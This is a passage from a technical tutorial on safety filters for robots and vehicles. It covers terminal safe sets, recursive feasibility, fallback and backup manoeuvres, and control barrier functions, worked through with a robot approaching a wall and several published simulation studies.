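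Their definition of "bounded safety" requires a policy to choose an action that begins a safe sequence of the required length whenever one exists. If none exists, any action satisfies the definition. With a half-second bound, a robot 1.4 metres from the wall at 3.8 m/s has no safe sequence, so it would satisfy the definition even by accelerating.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) notes that an agent whose shield has a limited look-ahead can start in a safe state and still reach a violation, if the action that causes the violation comes more steps before it than the shield looks ahead. The paper contrasts this with classical shields, which in effect have an infinite look-ahead but need a model of the environment in advance. Its own shield predicts the future with a learned model and samples the trajectories that the policy is most likely to follow,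 which makes a longer horizon practical.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives that horizon as 15 steps and still describes it as "fairly short-sighted". It adds a safety critic, a learned function that estimates what will happen after the simulation ends. This addresses what the simulation misses, but the filter is then only as reliable as the critic's estimates.

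### Ending every plan in a safe set

A filter can exclude states with no safe continuation by requiring the plan to avoid failure up to the horizon and end in a terminal safe set S, which has a controller κ that keeps the robot inside it. For the wall robot, S can contain every state in which the robot is stationary in front of the wall, and κ keeps it stationary.

Recursive feasibility then follows by induction. Suppose the filter has a plan of n actions,

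u₁, u₂, …, uₙ,

that takes the robot through the states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. None of these states is in the failure set, and xₙ is in S. The robot carries out u₁ and arrives at x₁. The filter can now drop u₁ from the plan and add the terminal controller's action at the end:

u₂, …, uₙ, κ(xₙ).

This plan also has n actions. It passes through x₂ to xₙ, which the filter has already checked, and then through one more state, which is in S because κ keeps the robot in S. The new plan therefore passes the same check. If the filter has a plan at the start, it has one at every later step. Every state the robot enters belongs to a plan that passed the check, so the robot never enters the failure set.

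The filter does not have to search for the new plan as long as it keeps the old one in memory. If the filter can find an acceptable plan that begins with the task policy's proposed action, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, it carries out u₂.

The proof assumes that the robot reaches x₁ and that the rest of the plan is still safe then. A gust of wind can break the first assumption, and a newly detected obstacle can break the second. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that passing a check against the current picture of the surroundings does not guarantee recursive feasibility once the sensors update that picture.

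With the terminal condition, the states from which an acceptable plan exists form a safe set inside the kernel. A longer horizon enlarges this set, because the filter can always extend a plan with κ. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the filter block safe actions instead of approving fatal ones.

A ground robot can often meet the condition most easily with a plan that ends in a full stop. *Inevitable collision states* also considers a robot with limited sensing in a partly unknown environment, where the planner has to leave the robot a way to avoid obstacles it has not yet seen.

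### What the terminal condition costs

Suppose the wall robot's filter keeps its 0.5-second horizon but now also requires the robot to be able to stop within that time. The brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 m/s in 0.5 seconds, so the robot may never drive faster than 1 m/s, even in an empty hall. At that speed, a 40-metre aisle takes 40 seconds, compared with 10 seconds at 4 m/s.

Extending the horizon to 2 seconds raises the limit to 4 m/s. In the earlier run, the filter would then have approved the move to 4.2 metres and rejected the move to 3.8 metres. Full braking from 4.2 metres stops the robot 20 centimetres short of the wall.

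The designer could also enlarge the terminal set. If S contains every state at least v²/(2b) metres from the wall, and κ is full braking, the robot can drive at 4 m/s with a horizon of a single step. This S is the viability kernel, so the filter is perfect. A line of algebra is enough to find the kernel for one robot and one wall, but no such formula is available for a drone in a cluttered room. In practice the designer has to trade off a longer horizon, which takes more computing time, against a larger terminal set, which takes more effort to construct and prove safe.

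The strict condition restricts a robot even more in crowds. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) reports that the set of possible inevitable collision states among many people is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. The paper replaces the strict test with an estimate of the collision probability from each state and lets the robot proceed if the estimate is acceptable. The robot can then move through the crowd, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

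### Leaving the terminal condition out

In model predictive control, a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Kim and colleagues say that practitioners often omit the terminal condition where a terminal set is hard to construct online, because the controller remains highly effective without it.

Their own filter can also run without a terminal set. It simulates several fallback policies for a limited time and considers only those that stay clear of the obstacles it can currently see. Because the robot discovers its surroundings as it moves, a terminal set that was safe at the last sensor update may contain an obstacle at the next. In simulations of indoor navigation, a highway with abrupt changes in grip, and a drone among moving obstacles, the filter had fewer failures than the comparison methods and took milliseconds to compute on average.

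Ongoing randomness is another reason to use a finite horizon. It often makes an eventual violation certain whichever action the controller takes, so an infinite-horizon check couldn't separate riskier actions from safer ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore limits its guarantees to the next few steps, over which the shield can still compare actions by risk.

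Short-horizon checks can prevent many collisions. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a shield that predicts where nearby people will be a few steps ahead and blocks forward moves that would cause contact. The shield was tested with two navigation policies, over 1,839 episodes each. It reduced the share of episodes ending in a collision from 37.8% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other. It worked best against collisions in which the robot moved into someone in front of it, reducing these by 82% and 93%, respectively.

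None of this shows that the robot stays safe outside the tested cases. Of the 95 collisions left for the better policy, 81 involved someone crossing the robot's path from the side or from behind, and the published counts do not show whether a terminal condition would have prevented them. A robot can also pass every test and then fail when one condition changes. With exact braking and a 1.5-second horizon, the wall robot would pass any number of tests at speeds up to 3 m/s, but it could hit the wall at 1 m/s on its first run at 4 m/s.

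Kim and colleagues write that the finite-horizon evaluation alone does not establish safety for all future time. They guarantee recursive feasibility only if the fallback policies are proven backup policies that meet further conditions.

A filter needs no explicit terminal condition if there is a proof that the robot can always reach a safe set by the end of the horizon. For the wall robot, a speed limit of bT is enough, because full braking then stops the robot within the T seconds that the filter checks for collisions. Without such a proof, the designer can claim only finite-horizon safety. That may be enough for a project, provided the designer states this limit in the specification.

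A terminal condition doesn't make a robot unconditionally safe. Among moving people, a plan that ends at rest supports only passive safety, since somebody can still walk into the stationary robot. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that ensuring safety forever is not generally possible.

The choice of check also matters when a policy learns behind the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect filter never fails during training and loses no performance in the long run. A check that lets the wall robot reach 3.8 metres at 4 m/s is not a perfect filter, so the theorem does not rule out failures during training.

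### Doomed, infeasible or stuck

A filter can log "no safe action found" even when the robot can still avoid a crash, because it looks only for actions that satisfy the constraint its designer chose. Whether a crash is inevitable depends on the robot and its surroundings, so the filter can also find an acceptable action when a crash is already inevitable.

At 3 metres from the wall and 4 m/s, the robot cannot avoid a collision, but the filter with the plain 0.5-second check still finds acceptable actions. Suppose instead that the robot is 3 metres away at 2 m/s, perhaps because somebody pushed it, and the filter requires it to come to rest within 0.5 seconds. No plan meets that condition, so the filter's problem is infeasible, even though full braking would stop the robot after 1 metre, 2 metres from the wall.

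A filter that simulates a single fallback policy can have the same problem. Kim and colleagues note that the simulation may end in a violation even though another policy would have kept the robot safe. In a filter based on a control barrier function, satisfying the constraint may require more braking than the motors can deliver.

In a deadlock, the robot stays safe but never completes its task. If it stands 10 centimetres from the wall and its goal is on the other side, the filter blocks every command to drive forward. It always accepts standing still, so the filter's problem remains feasible.

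Usage of these terms varies. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "deadlock" for a state in which no action is safe enough, which is infeasibility in the sense used here. In a deadlock, its shield allows only the safest available action.

Other filters respond to infeasibility differently. The Atari shield returns control to the original policy, He and colleagues' shield takes a random action, and Kim and colleagues switch to a separate contingency controller. If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, full braking avoids the collision, but returning control to a task policy that holds its speed leads to a crash 1.5 seconds later. A filter that finds no acceptable action should therefore still apply its best fallback. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating infeasibility as proof that a collision is unavoidable. A car whose software does this would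 start preparing for an impact that the brakes could still prevent.

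## Choosing the fallback manoeuvre and the state it must reach

A filter that checks actions by simulating its fallback can approve an action only if the fallback would work from the state the action leads to. Suppose the wall robot carries soup, so the designer chooses gentle braking at 1 m/s² as the fallback instead of full braking at 2 m/s². At 4 m/s the robot now needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4, so the filter has to intervene 4 metres earlier. The gentler fallback leaves the task policy less room to work in, even though the robot and the wall haven't changed.

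Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the set of states that a policy π can rescue its recoverable set. With F for the failure set, S₀ for the terminal safe set and T for the horizon, it is

R(π) = { x : φ(t, x) ∉ F for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ S₀ },

where φ(t, x) is the state the robot reaches after following π for t seconds from x. The task policy's own plans do not appear in this definition. The filter may therefore override a task policy that would have stayed safe by itself, a problem that Kim, Menon and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". Take an aircraft whose only fallback is a U-turn and whose route leads through a canyon narrower than the turn. Flying straight through may be perfectly safe, but the filter will not let the aircraft in.

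### Where the manoeuvre ends

A robot that swerves around a pillar is still moving almost as fast as before, perhaps towards a shelf. The swerve is a complete fallback only if another manoeuvre follows it, such as braking in the free space beyond the pillar. The designer therefore has to specify the state in which the fallback ends and show that the robot can stay in it.

Kim, Menon and colleagues also require a backup policy to bring the system back safely from every state in some neighbourhood of its terminal set. This matters because many natural terminal sets are infinitely thin, and, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the slightest push can take a system out of such a set. For example, if the terminal set requires a drone to hover at exactly zero velocity, a gust can push it out of the set, so the backup policy needs a controller that brings the drone back to rest.

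Staying in the terminal set may also use fuel or battery charge. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another one without running out of fuel. They use two kinds of terminal state that need no thrust: a fixed position ahead of or behind the other craft on its orbit, and an elliptical path around it. A hovering drone, by contrast, drains its battery, so the fallback has to end in a landing if the drone must stay safe after the battery is empty.

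The terminal set need not be large. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) reports that the set's size has almost no effect on the performance of its method. This is probably because a longer horizon can make up for a small set, as it did for the wall robot.

### How long it takes

A longer manoeuvre gives the filter more to predict, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction may become less accurate as the trajectory gets longer. For braking, Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, work out how much. Their planner for automated cars uses full braking as its fallback because it is simple to compute and consistently reduces the risk of a collision. If the errors in the speed v and the deceleration b are independent, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_b, the standard deviation of the braking distance is approximately

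√( (v/b)²·σ_v² + (v²/2b²)²·σ_b² ).

Suppose the wall robot's estimates of its speed and deceleration have standard deviations of 0.1 m/s and 0.2 m/s². The standard deviation of its braking distance is then about 14 centimetres at 2 m/s and 45 centimetres at 4 m/s. It more than triples because the effect of the deceleration error grows with the square of the speed. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the designer accepts a 1% chance of overshooting, the robot needs about a metre of clearance beyond its expected braking distance at 4 m/s.

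The manoeuvre should also be simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a small set of predefined recoveries, which engineers can check in advance and operators find easier to understand and trust. The F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions has one such manoeuvre, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine.

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

For a slow robot among fixed obstacles, stopping meets all these requirements. The robot can stop quickly and stay at rest using little energy. But stopping works only if the floor has enough grip and nothing runs into the robot afterwards.

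Kim and colleagues, who proposed the Policy Library CBF, simulated a car on a three-lane highway with a patch of black ice. The friction coefficient, which limits how hard the tyres can brake, falls from 1.0 on the dry road to 0.25 on the ice. At 10 m/s, a car braking all four wheels as hard as friction allows needs about 5 metres to stop on the dry road and about 20 metres on the ice. The filter learns the new friction value only once the car is on the patch, where one or two obstacles block some of the lanes. Braking is a valid backup policy on the dry road if the sensing range is long enough, but it can become invalid within one control cycle when the car reaches the ice.

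In 100 simulated runs at 10 m/s, four filters failed in 62% to 78% of cases when braking was their only fallback. Two of the four did better with a lane change. One of these failed in 78% of runs with braking, 30% with a left lane change and 14% with a right lane change. No fixed choice was enough, because the obstacle may be in the lane the car would enter. Policy Library CBF, which could choose among braking, both lane changes and the task policy's own plan, had no failures.

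### Swerving

Even on a good floor, swerving can avoid a collision in less distance than braking. Suppose the wall robot is heading for a pillar and can clear it by moving half a metre to one side. It can brake or accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², so the sideways move takes 0.71 seconds. At 4 m/s the robot travels 2.8 metres forward in that time, while braking to a stop would take 4 metres. At 2 m/s the swerve takes 1.4 metres and braking only 1 metre. Swerving is better at the higher speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it.

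Kim and colleagues compared stopping with upward and downward swerves for a simple robot approaching a round obstacle at 2 m/s. Each fallback recovered some states that the others lost, so none can replace the others. A filter that can use all three can recover any state that at least one of them recovers, and adding a fallback never makes this set smaller. However, each added fallback increases computing time, and a swerve needs free space to the side, which may not be available in a corridor.

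### Vehicles that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback usually ends in a path it can repeat or continue, and the designer has to leave room for that path. In a level turn at speed v and bank angle θ, the radius is v²/(g·tan θ), where g is gravitational acceleration. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and a 180-degree turn takes 37 seconds. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must therefore begin the turn at least 2.4 kilometres away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

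In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as the backup manoeuvre for a modified F-16. The terminal set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed the turn. The filter gradually mixes the manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the safety margin shrinks. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it kept the aircraft within the prescribed limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

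In a closed area, it is better for an aircraft's fallback manoeuvre to end in a circle than in a straight line. Flying straight away from a single straight boundary is safe for as long as the fuel lasts, but in a closed area the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) simulated a fixed-wing aircraft near a geofence, a virtual boundary that it must not cross. The backup policy turns the aircraft onto a circular path, and the terminal set includes only circles that lie far enough from the fence. They prove that the backup policy keeps the aircraft in this set.

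Some terrain leaves no room for an aircraft to loiter in a circle. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) marks on a terrain map where an aircraft can loiter at an acceptable distance from the ground. The aircraft can fly through unmarked regions but cannot loiter there, so its planned paths begin and end at loiter circles. If it has to abandon its route in an unmarked region, the planner looks for a path from its current state to the nearest suitable circle or another one it can reach. A safety filter would have to check that path before letting the aircraft enter the region.

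### Stretchers in a hospital corridor

A ground robot may also be unable to wait safely where it is. Kim and colleagues simulated a delivery robot in a hospital whose corridors are so narrow that an oncoming stretcher fills the usable width. Two or three stretchers approach at 3.0 m/s. If the robot stops, it stays in their path, and it cannot outrun them because its top speed is 2.85 m/s. It has to enter a side room and wait until they have passed before carrying on.

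The study covers 100 cases, with 20 arrangements of people in each of five scenarios. Each case has 50 moving people, and the robot can detect moving obstacles only within 24 metres and in its line of sight. A case counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal within three minutes without a collision and without the filter running out of acceptable actions.

Policy Library CBF has a library of fallbacks. For this task the library includes stopping, reversing and 12 directions of travel spread over 180 degrees. While the robot drives, the software adds a fallback for each nearby room whose doorway is reachable and within sensing range. The library also contains the task policy itself, here a conventional route follower. At every control step, the filter

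1. simulates each fallback for 7.2 seconds and records its smallest safety margin
2. discards every fallback whose margin is not positive
3. works out, for each of the others, which actions satisfy a barrier constraint, which limits how quickly the margin may shrink
4. selects the fallback that permits the largest set of actions and sends the motors the action in that set closest to the task policy's command.

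The selected fallback normally only sets the limits on the task policy's command, and the robot does not carry it out. If no fallback passes steps 2 and 3, the robot carries out the one with the largest margin. Kim and colleagues describe this as a best-effort response without a guarantee.

The paper compares the filter with four others that have a single fallback and two that have the whole library of fallbacks. The single fallback is to retrace the planned route backwards. Gatekeeper and model predictive shielding simulate the task policy followed by the fallback, while the other methods in the comparison use barrier constraints.

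| Filter | Available fallbacks | Success | Collision or infeasibility | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Library CBF | Library with side rooms | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| The same filter, but choosing the smallest correction | Library with side rooms | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Multiple-backup CBF | Library with side rooms | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper | Retracing the route | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Model predictive shielding | Retracing the route | 4% | 90% | 6% |
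| Backup CBF | Retracing the route | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Policy CBF | Retracing the route | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gap between 86% and 14% reflects the fallbacks at least as much as the filters. Retracing the route keeps the robot in the corridor, so with the four filters in the lower rows it had no way to get out of the stretchers' path. The study does not include a single-fallback filter that sends the robot to the nearest room, which might have done much better.

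The two filters that reached 0% and 1% could also have used the rooms, but both choose the fallback that requires the smallest immediate change to the task policy's command. Kim and colleagues explain that this rule can favour continuing along the route until there is too little time or space to escape. The 1% filter differs from the successful one only in how it chooses among the fallbacks, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that the choice matters.

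Preferring small corrections does not always lead to failure. In the black-ice runs, the multiple-backup filter used the same rule and had no failures, although it took almost half a second per step, compared with 6 milliseconds for Policy Library CBF. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach that waits until only one manoeuvre is left and starts it just before it is too late. That is reasonable if engineers have verified each manoeuvre and know when it stops being available. In the hospital, approaching stretchers can make a manoeuvre unsafe even if it was safe when the designers checked it.

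The best filter's 12% failure rate includes both collisions and infeasibility, so it does not show how often the robot hit something. Either way, that rate would be unacceptable for a real robot that meets stretchers every day.

### A worked example: backing away from a stretcher

The study's speeds also show how a short simulation can approve a retreat that cannot last. This calculation is not in the study and ignores any extra safety margin. If the robot is already retreating at its top speed, the stretcher gains on it by

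3.0 − 2.85 = 0.15 m/s.

Over 7.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by 1.08 metres. The retreat therefore passes a safety simulation of that length whenever the initial gap is larger than about 1.1 metres. With an initial gap of 3 metres, the retreat passes, but the stretcher catches the robot after 20 seconds unless the robot leaves the corridor first.

A robot at rest first has to speed up. At the study's maximum acceleration of 1.7 m/s², this takes 1.7 seconds and adds 2.4 metres to the gap it needs, so the check passes if the gap is larger than about 3.5 metres. If the robot is driving towards the stretcher at full speed, it has to brake and reverse, and the required gap rises to about 10.6 metres.

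Finding the problem by lengthening the simulation would take a lot of computation. If the robot is retreating at full speed with a gap of 10 metres, the collision is 67 seconds away, and the robot travels 190 metres in that time, which is longer than most hospital corridors. A terminal condition exposes the problem much earlier, because a robot moving in front of a faster stretcher is not in a state where it can stay safe. The retreat becomes a proper fallback if it reaches an open door and continues into the room.

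The same condition would matter for the room-entry fallbacks. In 7.2 seconds, the robot can travel at most about 16 metres if it starts from rest and must stop by the end. If the room is further away, the simulation ends while the robot is still on its way. The fallback can still pass the study's check, which requires only that nothing goes wrong during those 7.2 seconds.

### How many fallbacks are enough

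Kim and colleagues prove a theorem about when a library contains at least one fallback that stays safe until the horizon. They define the distance between two policies, starting from the same state x, as the largest difference between their predicted states at any time during the horizon:

d(π₁, π₂) = max over t from 0 to T of ‖φ₁(t, x) − φ₂(t, x)‖.

Suppose that for every policy the robot could follow, the library contains one no further away than δ. Suppose also that some policy, in the library or not, avoids failure throughout the horizon with a safety margin of at least γ. If the margin function changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, and

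δ < γ/L,

then the library contains a policy that also avoids failure throughout the horizon.

The library contains a policy whose trajectory stays within δ of the safe one. Its margin is lower by at most L·δ, which is less than γ, so it stays positive. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, L is 1. An escape route with half a metre of clearance then requires a library policy that stays less than half a metre from it at every moment.

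The number δ covers every policy the robot could follow, including those with sharp turns and changes of speed, so it is hard to calculate and may be large. The filter simulates its fallbacks and checks whether one of them works, without ever computing δ. The theorem is mainly useful for explaining why a tight space needs a finer library than an open one.

A warehouse simulation with a drone and 45 moving obstacles fits this explanation. The filter failed in 8 of 100 trials when its library contained four evenly spaced directions of travel, plus stopping and the task policy. With 64 directions, it did not fail. After 4 metres, a straight escape route midway between two library directions is about 3 metres from the closest library path with four directions, and about 20 centimetres with 64. The average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds, because the computer can simulate the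 fallbacks in parallel.

A large library does not always make much difference. In another simulated drone test, with 48 moving spheres, Policy Library CBF succeeded in all 100 trials, but one of the single-fallback filters succeeded in 99. To find out whether a large library would help much, the designer has to check whether one manoeuvre can get the robot out of every place where it will work.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a small rover among three pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual obstacles. On the quadrotor's onboard computer, the filter took about 32 milliseconds per step. These experiments show that the filter can run in real time on actual machines, but they did not recreate the hospital's combination of a blocked corridor and a faster vehicle.

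### When a fallback becomes a backup

The theorem covers only the next T seconds. In the hospital corridor, a library could satisfy it with a retreat that ends in a collision a minute later. Kim and colleagues therefore give separate guarantees for fallback and backup policies. If a fallback policy passes the simulation, the robot is guaranteed to be safe only up to the horizon, and only if it follows that policy.

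Whether a manoeuvre is a backup policy or only a fallback policy depends on where the robot uses it. Full braking, for example, is a backup policy in front of a fixed wall, but only a poor fallback policy in front of a stretcher that fills the corridor.

Kim and colleagues obtain recursive feasibility under these conditions:

- Every policy in the library is a backup policy.
- The margin computed from each policy's simulation is a valid control barrier function, so an available action can always satisfy the constraint derived from it.
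- The robot's dynamics and the safety constraints do not change.
- At the start, at least one policy has a positive margin.

The filter selects a policy with a positive margin, and the barrier constraint keeps that margin positive while the robot moves. The policy is therefore still acceptable at the next selection, so the filter always has at least one option. If it switches to another policy, the same reasoning applies. The robot also stays out of the failure set, because its current safety margin is never smaller than the margin predicted for the selected policy.

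The hospital simulation does not meet these conditions. The constraints change whenever the robot detects another person or stretcher, and the library contains manoeuvres that nobody has proved safe beyond 7.2 seconds. The simulation's 86% success rate is therefore an experimental result without a guarantee. Even a side room is a terminal safe set only if nobody pushes a bed into it while the robot waits there.

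Including the task policy in the library reduces unnecessary interventions, because the filter can then check the task policy's own predicted path. But a learned task policy is rarely a proven backup policy, and its path may be clear for 7.2 seconds and then lead to an unavoidable collision.

Adding one proven backup policy to such a library does not restore the guarantee, because the filter enforces only the constraint of the policy it has selected. If it selects an unproven policy because that permits more actions, the robot may leave the proven policy's recoverable set. The guarantee requires the filter to keep at least one proven backup policy available at every step, even when an unproven one would permit more actions.

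## Building a one-step filter with a control barrier function

A filter that simulates its fallbacks has to predict several seconds of motion in every control cycle. A control barrier function (CBF) lets the designer do that work in advance. It is a function h that assigns each state a number, which is zero or positive inside a chosen set and negative outside it. At runtime, the filter only checks how fast the proposed action would make h fall.

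Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and colleagues with the idea of a control barrier function and Ames and colleagues with later refining it. Older barrier functions could prove that a system with a finished controller stays inside a set, but they gave no direct way to design the controller, as *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) explains. Control barrier functions extended them to controller design, just as earlier work had extended Lyapunov functions from proving stability to designing stabilising controllers.

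### The barrier condition

Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes when the robot is in state x and takes action u. In continuous time, the filter accepts u if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive gain in units of 1 per second. (The general theory also allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) If h is a distance and α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 2 m/s when it is 2 metres and by at most 0.1 m/s when it is 10 centimetres. When it reaches zero, it may not fall at all.

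A filter that works in steps can compare h now with h at the end of the control cycle:

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − r)·h(x(k)), with r above 0 and at most 1.

Safety follows by induction. If h(x(k)) is at least zero, so is (1 − r)·h(x(k)), and therefore so is h(x(k+1)), which means h never becomes negative. In continuous time, the condition gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so h again stays at or above zero.

The proof assumes that the filter can always find an action that meets the condition. A function h is a valid barrier only if every state with h ≥ 0 has such an action within the motors' limits. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calls a function that has not been checked for this a candidate barrier. If h is valid and no state with h ≥ 0 is a failure, those states form a safe set. The filter can then guarantee safety for all time by checking one step at a time, because every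 action it approves leaves the robot with a safe continuation.

*SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the constraint set is generally not controlled-invariant, so a formula for that set is usually not a valid barrier. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls checking that a function is a barrier "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear systems with tight limits on the action.

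### Changing the action as little as possible

For many robots the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then linear in u, and the filter can find the smallest correction by solving

minimise ‖u − u_task‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x) and u ∈ U.

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and U is again the set of commands the motors can deliver. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle very quickly. If the task policy's command already meets both constraints, the filter passes it unchanged.

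The program has one barrier constraint per obstacle. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that testing the barriers separately does not establish that one action can satisfy them all. For example, a wall ahead may require the robot to brake at 1 m/s² or more, while a cart close behind requires it to brake at no more than 0.5 m/s².

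### Why distance is not a barrier

For the wall robot, the obvious candidate is the distance itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α·d.

The acceleration a, the only thing the filter can change, does not appear in the condition. With α = 1 per second and the wall 3 metres away, every action passes at 2.9 m/s, including full acceleration, and no action passes at 3.1 m/s. Braking changes the speed immediately but takes time to affect the distance. Over a 0.1-second cycle, full braking at 2 m/s² leaves the robot only one centimetre further from the wall than no braking.

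The distance d has relative degree two because the action first appears in its second derivative. It would be a valid barrier for a robot that could set its velocity instantly.

### Subtracting the stopping distance

A better candidate is the distance that would remain after a full stop,

h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the maximum braking rate. While the robot is moving towards the wall, this changes at the rate

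ḣ = −v·(1 + a/b).

Under full braking a = −b, so ḣ = 0. When h ≥ 0, −α·h is at most zero, so full braking always meets the condition ḣ ≥ −α·h, and h is a valid control barrier function. The same holds in discrete time, because a cycle of full braking leaves h unchanged. Lin and colleagues keep a vehicle between two walls by using one copy of this function for each wall.

Solving the condition for the acceleration gives

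a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1).

At 4 m/s and with b = 2 m/s², the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 1 per second | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 m | 0 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2 m | −1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1 m | −1.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

Both gains protect the same safe set, but with the lower one the robot has to start braking at 8 metres instead of 5. The filter is therefore more restrictive than it needs to be, even though h describes the viability kernel exactly. In discrete time, setting r = 1 removes this extra restriction, because the filter then only requires the next state to be in the kernel.

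A high gain can be dangerous if the filter checks the continuous-time condition only once per cycle. Suppose the gain α is 20 per second, the cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the robot is 4.3 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. The condition allows an acceleration of 1 m/s². One cycle later the robot is 3.9 metres away at 4.1 m/s and needs 4.2 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. The barrier is valid, but the condition held only at the start of the cycle, not throughout it. Checking h at the end of the cycle would have ruled out this acceleration, though that check is not always linear in the action.

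The formula h = d − v²/(2b) also leaves no reserve, since at the edge of the set the robot needs all the braking it has. Lin and colleagues propose measuring reserve by the largest share of the actuators' full capability that the robot needs anywhere on that edge to stay in the set. Here the share is 100%. If the designer sets b to 1.5 m/s² while the brakes can deliver 2 m/s², it falls to 75%, but the robot then needs 5.3 metres of clearance instead of 4 when moving at 4 m/s.

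The value of the barrier function h is a poor measure of safety. Lin and colleagues prove that a designer can change h to any positive value at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid barrier for the same set. A robot with h = 2 is therefore not necessarily safer than one with h = 1, which matters to anyone who logs h as a safety score or uses it in a reward.

### The higher-order construction

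The stopping-distance formula is easy to find for one robot and one wall. For more complicated robots, designers often start from the distance and apply the barrier condition twice. The first application gives v ≤ α·d. The designer then treats the margin in that inequality, α·d − v, as a barrier in its own right and limits how fast it may fall. With the same gain both times, the result is

a ≤ α²·d − 2α·v.

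The acceleration now appears, so the filter can enforce the condition, but the derivation does not account for how hard the robot can brake.

Suppose the robot comes round a corner at 3 m/s and first detects the wall when it is 3 metres away. With α = 1 per second, the condition requires

a ≤ 3 − 6 = −3 m/s².

The brakes can deliver only 2 m/s², so the program is infeasible. The robot needs just 2.25 metres to stop, and the stopping-distance barrier with the same gain would require 1.5 m/s² of braking.

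Tests may not reveal the problem. If the robot approaches from far away at a steady 4 m/s, the higher-order condition takes effect at 8 metres and never requires more than about 1.5 m/s² of braking. On such an approach, it requires more braking than the robot can deliver only at speeds above 5.4 m/s.

Raising the gain can cause the opposite error, in which the program is feasible but the robot has no safe continuation. At 1 metre from the wall and 3 m/s, the robot can no longer stop in time. Yet with α = 8 per second, the condition allows any acceleration up to 16 m/s², so the filter accepts any action the task policy outputs.

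Lin and colleagues tested retuning the gain during a run. Their simulated vehicle used this construction with a gain of 4, which they raised to 8 as soon as the program became infeasible. The program briefly became feasible again, but the vehicle then left the permitted area. A vehicle that braked as hard as possible from the start also left the area, so no gain could have prevented this.

Intrinsic infeasibility means that the chosen set contains states from which no controller can keep the robot inside it. The designer then has to shrink the set or fit stronger actuators. In representational infeasibility, the set is controlled-invariant and only the barrier function or its gain is badly chosen. In one example, doubling the gain makes the condition feasible throughout the set, with the same set and actuator limits.

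For the wall robot, the higher-order construction is valid if the robot has a top speed and α is no more than b divided by that speed. With a top speed of 4 m/s, α can be at most 0.5 per second. At that value, the robot must stay at least 8 metres from the wall when moving at 4 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance, and at least 2 metres away at 1 m/s, which is eight times its stopping distance.

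### When no action meets the condition

*V-OCBF* (2025) states that the formal guarantees of standard barrier programs generally assume unlimited actuation. Real motors have limits, so an implementation needs a rule for when no action within those limits passes the filter.

The usual answer is slack. The program gets an extra variable δ, which relaxes the barrier condition at a price:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² + λδ²
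subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x) − δ and u ∈ U.

The weight λ sets the penalty on the slack δ. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) stresses that δ should appear only in the barrier constraints, since relaxing the actuator limits would not change what the motors can do. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe.

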